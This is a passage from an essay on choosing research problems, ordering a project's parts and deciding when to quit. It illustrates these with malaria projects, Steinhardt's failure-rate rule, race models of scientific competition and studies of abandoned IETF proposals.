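*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the DeepMind post, warns that the more people optimise a proxy task, the more likely it is to drift from the goal it stands for. Researchers can partly guard against this by keeping a second task in reserve and never tuning the method to it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* is more critical. It objects to measuring progress by proxy tasks instead of betting that a real understanding of networks will eventually prove useful in ways nobody can specify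 yet. A reserve task doesn't address this objection, which is about whether such tasks can measure understanding at all.

### What would failure teach?

*How To Choose A Subproblem* suggests asking what you will have gained if the project fails halfway. You may have facts, skills or equipment you can use on the next problem, or know which techniques nearly worked and whether the problem was harder than it looked. Writing the answer down before starting helps, because almost any failure can seem instructive afterwards.

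Other people can learn from a failure only if they hear about it. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from chemistry. In 2016 Paul Raccuglia and colleagues trained a program on failed attempts to make new compounds, which laboratories normally leave in their notebooks. The program was then better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds.

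Researchers can also use the promise of learning something as an excuse for a detour. *How To Choose A Subproblem* gives an example from its author's early career, when they were convinced that understanding the Sakai–Sugimoto model, a string-theory description of the force that holds atomic nuclei together, would make all their problems go away. It didn't help with the problem at hand or with anything since. The essay still encourages beginners to follow some of these interests, since most of their work is ahead of them, as long as they admit that they are training themselves and not solving the problem.

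### Is there a reasonable attack?

The mathematician Richard Hamming spent thirty years at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm. In *You and Your Research*, the transcript of a 1986 talk, he says that a problem's consequences don't make it important unless someone has a reasonable way to attack it (Hamming, 2008). Time travel, teleportation and antigravity would have enormous consequences, but nobody at Bell Labs worked on them because nobody knew how to begin.

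Over lunch, Hamming asked the laboratory's chemists what the important problems in their field were, then which important problems they were working on, and finally why they were working on anything else. Months later, one chemist told him he had thought about the question all summer. That chemist went on to lead his department, and Hamming never heard of the others again. This is weak evidence that the question helped him, since the chemist who took it seriously may already have been the most able.

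Richard Hamming said that famous scientists often make the mistake of refusing to work on small problems, which can grow into large ones as acorns grow into oaks. He thought Claude Shannon had made this mistake after founding information theory.

*How To Choose A Subproblem* proposes judging an attack on a problem first by how complete your best plan is, then by how many plans you have, then by how short they are. Suppose, for illustration, that each step of a plan has a 90% chance of working. A five-step plan then has a 59% chance of working, while a ten-step plan has only a 35% chance. Having more plans also helps, because if three independent plans each have a 30% chance of working, there is a 66% chance that at least one will.

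Experts can badly misjudge whether a problem is solvable. Kenneth Ribet, whose theorem connected Fermat's Last Theorem to elliptic curves, later said he had been among the many who thought the remaining conjecture completely inaccessible. Wiles spent seven years on it and succeeded. But we rarely hear about people who spent seven years on a conjecture that was inaccessible, so his success is a poor reason to ignore whether a problem seems solvable.

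A problem can also be so easy that nobody learns much from solving it. A researcher usually loses only a day to a problem like that, but can lose years to an impossible one.

### Would it be solved anyway?

People in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most useful ways to spend time and money, compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt turned these into three factors whose product is the good that one more person does:

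(good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in people) × (percentage increase in people ÷ extra person)

The intermediate terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra person. Suppose two problems would each be worth 1,000 units of good to solve completely, and every 1% increase in the people working on either one solves another 0.1% of it. If ten people work on the first, an eleventh is a 10% increase, which solves 1% of the problem and does 10 units of good. If 1,000 people work on the second, one more is a 0.1% increase, which solves 0.01% of the problem and does 0.1 units. The extra person therefore does a hundred times as much good on the more neglected problem.

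This works best for whole fields. For a single small problem, which somebody will solve once, a more natural question is how much sooner your work will bring the solution. If another team would finish two years later, your contribution is two years' use of the result. For instance, without Charpentier and Doudna's paper on Cas9, biologists would probably have waited only months longer for the method, because the Vilnius group was working on Cas9 too.

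A researcher can check how neglected a problem is by finding out who is working on it and who has stopped. The people who stopped are especially worth asking, because they may know a good reason for the neglect. The formula can also overstate what one more person would achieve in an empty field. Some work, such as a clinical trial, needs several people, so one person alone may achieve nothing.

### Could it do harm?

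Before starting work that could be misused, a researcher can ask who else could use the result and what they would do with it. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin made versions of bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. They hoped to learn which mutations to watch for in nature, but the same knowledge might help someone make a dangerous virus. A US advisory board asked them to leave out details, then accepted revised papers, which appeared in 2012. Wei Dai, writing about visible safety problems, argues that even a harmless result may lead others to take risks sooner.

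A researcher's own judgement may not be enough to tell whether a project is safe. Suppose ten groups each consider a harmful project, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. There is a 65% chance that at least one will go ahead. If she finds that several capable groups had the same idea and decided against it, she should give their reasons more weight than her own confidence.

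Nearly every useful result has some harmful use, so this question can also become a reason to do nothing. One reader of the DeepMind post hesitated to encourage more people to follow their curiosity, even in AI safety, because curiosity had driven much of the progress that made AI dangerous. That concern is too broad to help anyone choose a problem, because curiosity motivates harmless projects as well as harmful ones.

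### Feasibility and interest

In *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem*, the biologist Uri Alon (2009) plots candidate problems on a graph by their feasibility, measured for example by the expected time to finish, and by how much knowledge they would add. A researcher can discard any problem that is worse than another on both measures. The remaining problems form the Pareto front, where she can gain on one measure only by giving up something on the other.

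Suppose four problems would take 1, 2, 3 and 5 years and add 2, 6, 5 and 9 units of knowledge. The second is quicker than the third and adds more, so there is no reason to choose the third. Alon would give a new student the one-year problem, because an early success builds confidence. The head of a new laboratory might prefer the five-year one, especially if it divides into smaller projects for students. Alon observes that many projects are difficult and uninteresting, partly because scientists assume that a hard problem must be a good one.

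His laboratory doesn't let new members commit to a problem for three months. That is 5% of a five-year project, so the search is worthwhile if it leads to a problem on which each month's work is worth about 5% more. In a 2024 essay in the journal *Cell*, the bioengineer Michael Fischbach similarly complained that scientists often spend days choosing a problem and years solving it. According to Stanford Engineering's *How to pick*, he treats the choice as the first step towards a solution. Fischbach also compares a project's impact with its chance of success, and advises people to fix one feature of a project at a time. For example, a researcher might commit to malaria but leave the method open, or commit to a method and look for the disease it suits best.

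Alon says that interest is personal, and suggests asking which problem you would work on if you were the only person on earth. The answer may predict who will keep going when experiments fail, but a researcher who wants to end malaria can't use it to judge whether her problem will help. His two axes also leave out harm and what others would do anyway, so a problem on the front can still be a poor choice.

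### Two malaria problems

Suppose a researcher who wants to help end malaria is considering two projects. One is a cheap blood test for people who carry so few parasites that they don't feel ill. These people can still infect mosquitoes, but ordinary rapid tests often miss them. A more sensitive rapid test went on sale in 2017, but it missed many infections that laboratories can detect from parasite DNA.

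The other project concerns the gene drive that Crisanti's group used to wipe out caged mosquitoes. The drive uses Cas9 to cut a fertility gene. A mosquito can become resistant if its cells repair the cut so that the gene still works but Cas9 no longer recognises it. The group chose a gene that tolerates almost no change, and saw no such resistance in its cages. The researcher could repeat the experiment with mosquitoes from many wild populations, whose genes vary more.

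| Question | More sensitive blood test | Resistance to the gene drive |
|---|---|---|
| Who would use it? | Health workers in districts close to elimination | Regulators and the few groups that develop gene drives |
| Does it survive a change of route? | Yes, on any route that involves finding carriers | No, it matters only if governments accept gene drives |
| Does it keep the difficulty? | Yes, if she tests it on real carriers | Partly, because a rare mutation may appear among millions of wild mosquitoes but not in a cage |
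| What would failure teach? | Mainly the limits of one chemical method | Which stretch of DNA not to rely on |
| Is there a reasonable attack? | Yes, improving existing tests | Yes, the drive and the cages exist |
| Would it be solved anyway? | Probably, since companies could sell it | Perhaps not for years |
| Could it do harm? | Little, apart from unnecessary treatment | An escaped mosquito could spread the drive across borders |

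The blood test looks better on use, route and harm, while the gene drive looks better on failure and neglect. To compare them further, the researcher needs at least rough numbers. Suppose the blood test would be worth 10 and has a 60% chance of working, a 90% chance of being needed and a 20% chance that nobody else would make it soon. Its expected value is 10 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 1.1. If the gene drive result would be worth 100, with corresponding chances of 25%, 20% and 60%, its expected value is 3.

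The comparison depends heavily on the estimated 20% chance that governments will accept gene drives. If the true figure is below about 7%, the blood test is better. So the researcher should probably talk to regulators before she breeds any mosquitoes. She also has to decide whether she can contain them, and if she can't, the project's expected value doesn't matter.

### Do these questions predict success?

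Nobody seems to have tested the lists of Hamming, Alon or Fischbach by scoring small problems in advance and then checking which ones helped with a large problem. Hamming drew his lessons mainly from scientists who had succeeded, as Comroe and Dripps drew theirs from successful medical advances, so he couldn't tell how many people had followed the same advice and failed.

Grant reviewers judge several of these things together, including a project's importance and its plan. Li and Agha found that projects with better scores tended to produce more citations and patents. But Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed their data in 2016 and found that scores hardly predicted productivity among the best-scored fifth of applications. In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications in a copy of the NIH process, and reviewers of the same application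 didn't agree with one another. There is little reason to trust reviewers to rank good projects, though they may be able to recognise weak ones.

The best evidence for a single criterion comes from drug development. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues reported that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to get from the first human trials to the market if human genetics had linked their target to the disease. Checking for such a link is close to checking whether a small problem keeps the difficulty of the large one, since the evidence comes from people and not from mice. Companies might have tried harder with these drugs, which would exaggerate the effect.

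A test with a ratio of 2.6 is far weaker than the imaginary test that raised the share of useful problems from 5% to 30%. Problems that passed the imaginary test were about 26 times as likely to be useful as those that failed it. If a tenth of all candidates passed the weaker test, it would raise the share from 5% to about 11%. It would still be worth using, because it would more than double the researcher's chance of choosing a useful problem.

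AstraZeneca began to ask a list of questions about each drug project, including whether it had the right target, the right patients and an acceptable level of safety. In 2018 Paul Morgan and colleagues at the company reported that the share of drug candidates that completed the last stage of trials had risen from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. The rise is encouraging, but the company made other changes over the same years and had no comparison group. The results also don't show which question helped, or whether similar questions would work where success is harder to define.

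### Genes that nobody studies

Scientists often choose problems for reasons that have little to do with these questions. Most research on human genes, for example, deals with a small minority of them. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (2018), Thomas Stoeger and colleagues found that they could largely predict the number of papers on a gene from its physical, chemical and biological properties, such as its length and how active it is in cells. Many of these properties made a gene easier to study with the methods of the 1980s and 1990s.

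This is a problem because the convenient genes are not always the important ones. The researchers found many neglected genes with strong links to disease. They also found that doctoral students and postdocs who worked on little-studied genes were about half as likely to later run their own laboratories. A young scientist may therefore have good reason to avoid a gene even when they know it is important and neglected. Alon similarly criticizes scientists who choose whatever will get them into a valued journal and then into a permanent job.

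### What AI tools make easy

New tools can change which problems are convenient. Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 41.3 million papers to study how AI affects science. As Bisht and colleagues report, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI use was also associated with a 4.63% fall in the range of topics scientists studied and 22% less engagement between scientists.

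More productive scientists may have adopted AI sooner, so the first comparison doesn't prove that the tools caused the difference. The narrowing of topics is also small, but it has a plausible explanation, since AI methods need plenty of data and a measurable score to optimize, and many problems have neither.

Bisht and colleagues illustrate this with solid materials for batteries. A program can propose thousands of materials that should conduct ions well. But the real obstacle may be keeping a material stable where it touches the rest of the battery, or making it in a factory, and a person has to decide which of these problems to work on. Asking an AI system for ideas may not widen the choice much. When Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models for hypotheses in two scientific fields, the answers were very similar. If many laboratories consult such models, they may end up with the same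 list of ideas.

Ting and colleagues point out that AI also makes some laborious projects feasible for the first time. That could help with neglected problems if scientists spend the saved time on them. They worry that scientists' unstated criteria for choosing problems may shift towards what AI makes easy without anyone deciding to change them. A researcher can at least ask whether she would still want the answer to her question if the AI tool didn't exist.

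### When too many people join a race, or too few

Even scientists who judge a problem correctly can divide themselves badly among problems. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, model an important problem as a race. The winner gets a prize *V*, everyone else gets nothing, and each entrant pays a fixed cost *F* to learn the techniques. Scientists differ in their ability *h*, which includes money and equipment. Each one's chance of winning is her share of the total ability *H* in the race. Entrants also give up other research, at a cost of *x* per unit of ability and time. If *d* is the difficulty of the problem, a scientist can expect to gain

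(*V* − *xd*) × *h*/*H* − *F*.

In one example, *V* is 20, *d* is 5, *x* is 1 and *F* is 4. Alice's ability is 10, Bob's is 5 and Carol's is 4. If Alice and Bob enter, Alice can expect to gain 6 and Bob 1. Carol would lose 0.84 by joining them, so she stays out.

Society benefits from an earlier answer, whoever finds it. The expected time to a solution is *d*/*H*, which is 0.5 for Alice alone, 0.33 with Bob and 0.26 with Carol as well. Suppose society bears the same fixed costs and values future benefits as much as present ones. Bob's entry is then worthwhile only if the solution is worth more than 24 per unit of time, and Carol's only if it is worth more than 57. (The total amount of other research they give up is the same in each case, because a larger group finishes sooner.) Scientists who think only about their chance of winning enter in the same numbers whatever the solution is worth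 to society, so one too many enters if it is worth 10 and one too few if it is worth 100.

Bergstrom and colleagues also question the common view that publishing partial results always speeds up science. They imagine two microbiologists, Daniela and Elton, who want to know how a songbird bacterium began to infect poultry. Sequencing its genome earns a large prize and costs little to start. Working out the mechanism earns half as much and costs more to start. If scientists can publish the first stage separately, Elton joins in the sequencing but then drops out because he expects to lose by continuing. If they can publish only the complete solution, he stays to the end.

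Bergstrom and colleagues report that society is better off in the second case, by 55.28 to 51.03, but these totals don't seem to follow from their assumptions. A recalculation confirms that the complete solution arrives about 5% sooner if nobody can publish the first stage. But both scientists then pay to start both stages and repeat some of each other's work, which outweighs the benefit of finishing sooner unless the solution is worth roughly ten times what the example assumes.

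The model still plausibly explains why people leave hard later stages unfinished. Once someone has claimed the credit for the easy part, the rest may not be worth a competitor's time, even if the large problem depends on it. A researcher who cares more about the large problem than about credit can look for these abandoned stages, and the people who left them can usually tell her why they stopped.

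## Which part should be tackled first, and when should it be abandoned?

Some projects succeed only if every part does. To develop a malaria drug, for example, a researcher has to make a compound, show that it kills the parasite and show that people can take it safely. If the parts are independent, their order doesn't affect her chance of finishing, but it does affect how much time she loses if one fails.

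### The hardest part first

People often advise starting with the hardest part, unless an easier one will help with it or show whether it is possible. The easy parts are tempting to do first because you know how to do them and can see progress every day, but if the hardest part then proves impossible, that work is wasted.

Starting with the hardest part is good advice only if the project really needs that part. Suppose a company is building an app that lets parents book nursery places. It has to check every nursery's licence and attract enough parents and nurseries in each town. It would also like every phone to show exactly which places are free at all times, even when the connection fails, which is by far the hardest part. Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved in 2002 that if connections can fail, no network of computers can guarantee both that every request gets an answer and that every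 answer is up to date. A company that started there could not succeed, although its customers would be satisfied with an app that is occasionally a few minutes out of date.

"Hardest" can also mean either slowest or most likely to fail. A long calculation may take days even if the researcher has done many like it and is sure to succeed, while a quick experiment could easily fail because nobody has tried anything similar. *Research as a stochastic decision process* (Steinhardt, 2018) recommends starting with whatever is most informative per unit of time, which here is the experiment. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, had made little progress for over a year before he adopted this approach, and afterwards finished a project about every four months. He changed other things too, so this is only weak evidence that the approach works.

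### Chance of failure per hour

Take two parts, A and B. Their chances of success are *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub>, and they take times *t*<sub>A</sub> and *t*<sub>B</sub>. Suppose the researcher finds out whether a part has failed only when she gets to the end of it. If she starts with A, she spends *t*<sub>A</sub> on it whatever happens and goes on to B only if A succeeds, so the expected time is *t*<sub>A</sub> + *p*<sub>A</sub>*t*<sub>B</sub>. If she starts with B, it is *t*<sub>B</sub> + *p*<sub>B</sub>*t*<sub>A</sub>. The first is shorter when

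(1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>)/*t*<sub>A</sub> > (1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>)/*t*<sub>B</sub>.

So she should start with the part that has the highest value of (1 − *p*)/*t*, its chance of failure divided by the time it takes. If the parts take equally long, this is the one most likely to fail, and if they are equally likely to fail, it is the quickest.

With more than two parts, the researcher can sort the whole list by this ratio, because swapping any two neighbouring parts that are in the wrong order saves time and leaves the rest of the schedule as it was. Steinhardt thought this method became impractical with more than two parts because the number of possible orders grows so fast, but sorting avoids having to compare them all.

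In Steinhardt's example, an easy part has a 90% chance of success and takes 30 minutes, and a hard part has a 40% chance and takes four hours. Starting with the easy part takes 30 + 0.9 × 240 = 246 minutes on average. Starting with the hard part takes 240 + 0.4 × 30 = 252 minutes, so the easy part should come first.

But failure often becomes clear before the researcher finishes a part. Suppose this is equally likely to happen in any minute of work, however long she has already spent on the part. If failures arrive at a rate *λ*, the chance of getting through a part that takes time *t* is *e*<sup>−*λt*</sup>. This equals *p*, so *λ* = −ln(*p*)/*t*, and she should start with the part with the highest *λ*.

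| | Easy part | Hard part |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, *p* | 90% | 40% |
| Time to complete, *t* | 0.5 hours | 4 hours |
| (1 − *p*)/*t*, if failure shows only at the end | 0.20 per hour | 0.15 per hour |
| −ln(*p*)/*t*, if failure can show at any time | 0.21 per hour | 0.23 per hour |

The second rule puts the hard part first, because a part likely to fail will now often fail early. The hard part takes 157 minutes on average instead of 240, while the easy part takes about 28 instead of 30. Both rules divide the chance of failure by the expected time spent on the part, and they differ only in how they calculate that time.

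The order hardly matters in this example, because the better one saves six minutes under the first assumption and less than two under the second. It matters much more in another of Steinhardt's examples, where one part takes 12 hours and has a 90% chance of success, and the other takes two hours and has a 65% chance. If failure shows only at the end of a part, starting with the short part takes 9.8 hours on average and starting with the long one takes 13.8.

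Researchers can only guess at these probabilities, as Steinhardt admits. But mistakes matter least when the ratios are close, because the two orders are then almost equally good. In the second example, the short part's ratio is about 20 times the long part's, so even a poor guess would probably give the right order.

### Cheap tests before full work

A researcher can learn whether a part is likely to fail without finishing it. Steinhardt recommends testing the feasibility of every part as far as possible before completing any of them. For instance, someone who wants to train a program on a large collection of text may need weeks to prepare the text, but she can download a few thousand examples in an afternoon and read some of them. If they are unsuitable, she has saved weeks of work.

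We can treat such a test as one more part of the project. Suppose that in the first example, a 20-minute check would reveal half of the hard part's failures. The hard part fails 60% of the time, so the check would end the project 30% of the time. Its ratio is therefore 0.9 per hour, more than four times the easy part's, so it should come first. The whole project then takes about 192 minutes on average (20 + 0.7 × 246) instead of 246. The check would still save time if it took an hour.

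Another kind of test replaces a difficult part with an unrealistically good substitute. Before spending years on a cheap blood test for malaria, a researcher could test everyone in a few villages with a slow, expensive laboratory method and treat all the carriers she finds. If malaria hardly falls, a cheap test that finds fewer carriers is unlikely to do better. She could also try the ordinary rapid test in similar villages. If it reduces malaria almost as much as the laboratory method does, a new test could improve on it only slightly.

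She learns from this how much a new test could achieve, but not whether anyone can make one. If that is her main doubt, she should start with the chemistry instead. Steinhardt similarly warns against using a substitute for the part that causes most of the uncertainty.

Mathematicians can sometimes test a planned proof with little work by looking for a counterexample to one of its steps, like the one that invalidated Lamé's proof. They can also check whether a method would prove something they know to be false. For example, a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has to use the fact that the exponent is greater than 2. Otherwise it would also show that no two squares add up to a square, which is false because 3² + 4² = 5².

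### The case for repairing an approach

*How To Choose A Subproblem* objects that Steinhardt's calculation treats an approach as dead when one part fails, and treats the work on the other parts as worthless. The essay points to the Manhattan Project and general relativity, where people who believed in the basic idea overcame one seemingly insurmountable obstacle after another. (As with Wiles, we hear less about people who were just as determined and failed.)

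The essay argues more convincingly that doing easy work first can make the hard part easier. Someone who has learned the basic facts and practised the techniques is more likely to find a way to repair a failing approach. If she tackles the hardest part on her first day and fails, her inexperience may be more to blame than the approach.

In the example with the 12-hour and two-hour parts, starting with the short part takes 9.8 hours on average and succeeds 58.5% of the time, which is about 16.8 hours of work per success. If doing the long part first taught the researcher something useful for the short one, it would have to raise the short part's chance of success from 65% to about 92% to make up for the extra time. That is a lot to expect, although the required improvement would be smaller if she could use some of the work elsewhere after a failure. In the first example, where the two orders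 were almost equal, even a slight improvement would decide which part to do first.

The objection applies more to the formula than to the rest of Steinhardt's advice. He says that a failed experiment usually rules out only one of many ways of carrying out an idea. If an idea has three steps that affect one another, and each can be done in ten ways, there are 1,000 versions to try. He therefore asks why an attempt failed, so that he can avoid versions that would fail for the same reason and see whether there is a way round the problem. He once spent months on a series of approaches before realising that they were all failing for the same reason. He doesn't consider feeling discouraged a reason to abandon an idea, but he does consider it a good reason to look for a proof that the idea can't work.

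Steinhardt's order is most useful when a project needs a part that has no substitute and the other work would be worth little without it. The essayist says that the Alignment Research Center sets its overall agenda largely this way for these reasons, but that most of the essayist's own daily projects there are different. The two malaria projects from the previous section differ in the same way. If no government will ever allow the release of a gene drive, the plan fails however good the laboratory work is, so that is the first thing to find out. If one chemical method for the blood test fails, the researcher can try another on the blood samples she has already collected.

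### How fruitless effort changes the odds

Each attempt that achieves nothing should make the researcher less confident in the idea. Their confidence should fall faster if a good idea would have led to success quickly.

*Learning When to Quit* (Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino, 2018) examines when people give up on proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a voluntary organisation that develops technical standards for the internet. The organisation's archives are unusual because they include failed proposals. Anyone can submit a proposal, and its authors revise it until there is a rough consensus in favour of publishing it or they give up. Of 16,091 proposals, only 24% were published. Almost 40% were never revised, but once a proposal had reached its fifth version, the chance that its authors would give up at any given point was below 10%.

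In the economists' main estimate, 59% of proposals were good, meaning they could have reached a consensus. Each revision gave a good proposal about a 17% chance of reaching one and a bad proposal no chance. Out of 100 new proposals, 59 are good, and about 10 of those succeed at the first revision. The 90 that fail include 49 good proposals and 41 bad ones, and the authors can't tell which kind they have. The chance that theirs is good has fallen from 59% to 49/90, or about 54%.

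If *p* is the chance that an idea is good at the start and *b* is the chance that a good idea succeeds at each attempt, the chance that it is good after *n* failed attempts is

*p*(1 − *b*)<sup>*n*</sup> / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *b*)<sup>*n*</sup>).

| Failed revisions | Chance that the proposal is good | Chance that the next revision succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 54% | 9.3% |
| 5 | 36% | 6.2% |
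| 10 | 18% | 3.1% |

This suggests that if success is worth 20 times the effort of a revision, the authors should keep revising as long as the next revision has more than a 5% chance of succeeding. That chance is about 5.4% after six failures and 4.8% after seven, so they should stop after the seventh. The effort already spent shouldn't affect the decision, because they can't recover it. If the effort or reward changes as the work goes on, the stopping point will change too.

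Ganglmair and colleagues also estimated that only 31% of the good proposals survived to publication. Abandoning the others may have been reasonable, because most proposals had only a modest payoff and their authors had other things to do. The 31% figure is also inferred from a model. Nobody checked which abandoned proposals could have succeeded, and under other assumptions the estimated share of good proposals ranged from 29% to 75%. A proposal can also reach consensus without being technically the best.

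Experienced authors learned faster whether their proposals were good, and so did authors whose proposals received more attention on the organisation's email lists. Larger teams didn't learn faster. The emails may have helped, but people may also write more about a proposal that is already doing well.

The economists then simulated authors who misjudged their chances. Pessimists missed some good ideas but still did fairly well, while overconfident authors did much worse because they kept revising bad ones. However, this model assumes that an abandoned project is worth nothing, the same assumption that *How To Choose A Subproblem* criticises in Steinhardt's model. If failed projects leave useful skills and facts, persisting with them is less wasteful than the simulation suggests.

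How a funder pays researchers can also affect when they stop. In the simulations, paying part of the cost of every revision produced more research than offering a prize for publication, but much of the money went to bad ideas. A prize gave authors less reason to continue as they became more pessimistic. The 2018 paper found that only prizes could increase the total benefit once the authors' own costs were counted, and only if the prizes were small. *Learning When to Quit* (Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino, 2025), the journal version, says that the best policy depends on how much the research benefits other people.

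### A bad approach or a hard problem?

In that calculation, authors know how quickly a good proposal tends to succeed, but researchers often don't. If an approach has produced nothing after a year, it may be flawed, or it may be sound but need more time.

The economist Nicholas Wu's *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) models someone in this position who can spend resources at any time to think up a new approach. Each approach is either valid or flawed. Only a valid approach can solve the problem, and it does so faster if the problem is easy.

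If a problem solver knows how difficult the problem is, her best strategy is to spend a fixed amount of effort on each approach and never return to one she has left. A new approach always looks as promising as the last one did at the start, so she has no reason to go back. If she doesn't know the difficulty, she should alternate between new approaches and old ones, and spend longer on each before she thinks up another.

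In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and a valid approach works twice as fast on an easy problem. The solver spends 1.06 units of time on her first approach and fails. The chance that the approach is valid has now fallen to 41%, and the chance that the problem is hard has risen to 60%. She then spends 1.06 units on a second approach and fails again, which raises the chance that the problem is hard to 69%. The first failure is now slightly weaker evidence that the first approach is invalid, so its chance of being valid rises to 43%, even though she has done no more work on it.

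This alone wouldn't justify returning to it, because a valid approach will also take longer if the problem is hard. Overall, the first approach's expected rate of success falls by less than 1% while she works on the second. But the expected rate for a new approach falls by about 7%, and a new approach takes effort to think up. So she goes back and divides her time between the first two for a while before thinking up a third.

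Andrew Wiles completed his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by returning to an approach he had abandoned. After reviewers found a gap in the proof in 1993, he spent months trying to repair the method that had failed. In September 1994, while trying to work out exactly why it had failed, he realised that the reason would let him complete the earlier approach, about three years after he had given it up. The case also supports Steinhardt's advice to find out why something failed, and the essayist's point that failed work can be useful later.

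In Wu's model, the solver never stops looking for new approaches if the problem can be solved even when it is hard. After enough failures, she concludes that all her existing approaches are probably flawed. She learns nothing about how hard the problem is from working on a flawed approach, so her estimate of the difficulty drifts back to its starting level, at which she was willing to try a new approach. If a hard problem might be impossible, she stops after some maximum number of approaches.

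A real researcher may still be right to give up on a solvable problem, because she could spend the time on something else. Wu's solver has no other problem to work on and loses nothing by continuing except the delay. The model is more useful for deciding when to change approach than when to leave a problem. Other evidence also suggests that trying new directions helps. In *Exploit or Explore?*, a study of how scientific laboratories allocate their resources, simulations suggest that the laboratories would have had substantially less output and fewer citations if they had not explored.

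All these calculations depend on the researcher's estimate of her own chances, which are hard for her to judge after years of work. *How To Choose A Subproblem* recommends that she tell other people what she has tried and ask whether they would continue. Her adviser is the obvious person to ask, but someone else may be better if she finds it hard to admit to her adviser that she is stuck. The essay argues that giving up too late usually does more harm than giving up too early, because staying can waste years and people who leave early keep the skills they have gained. The essayist dropped a problem in graduate school after a chance conversation with a postdoc. Someone else solved it about four years later, with a complicated argument quite unlike anything the essayist had been trying.
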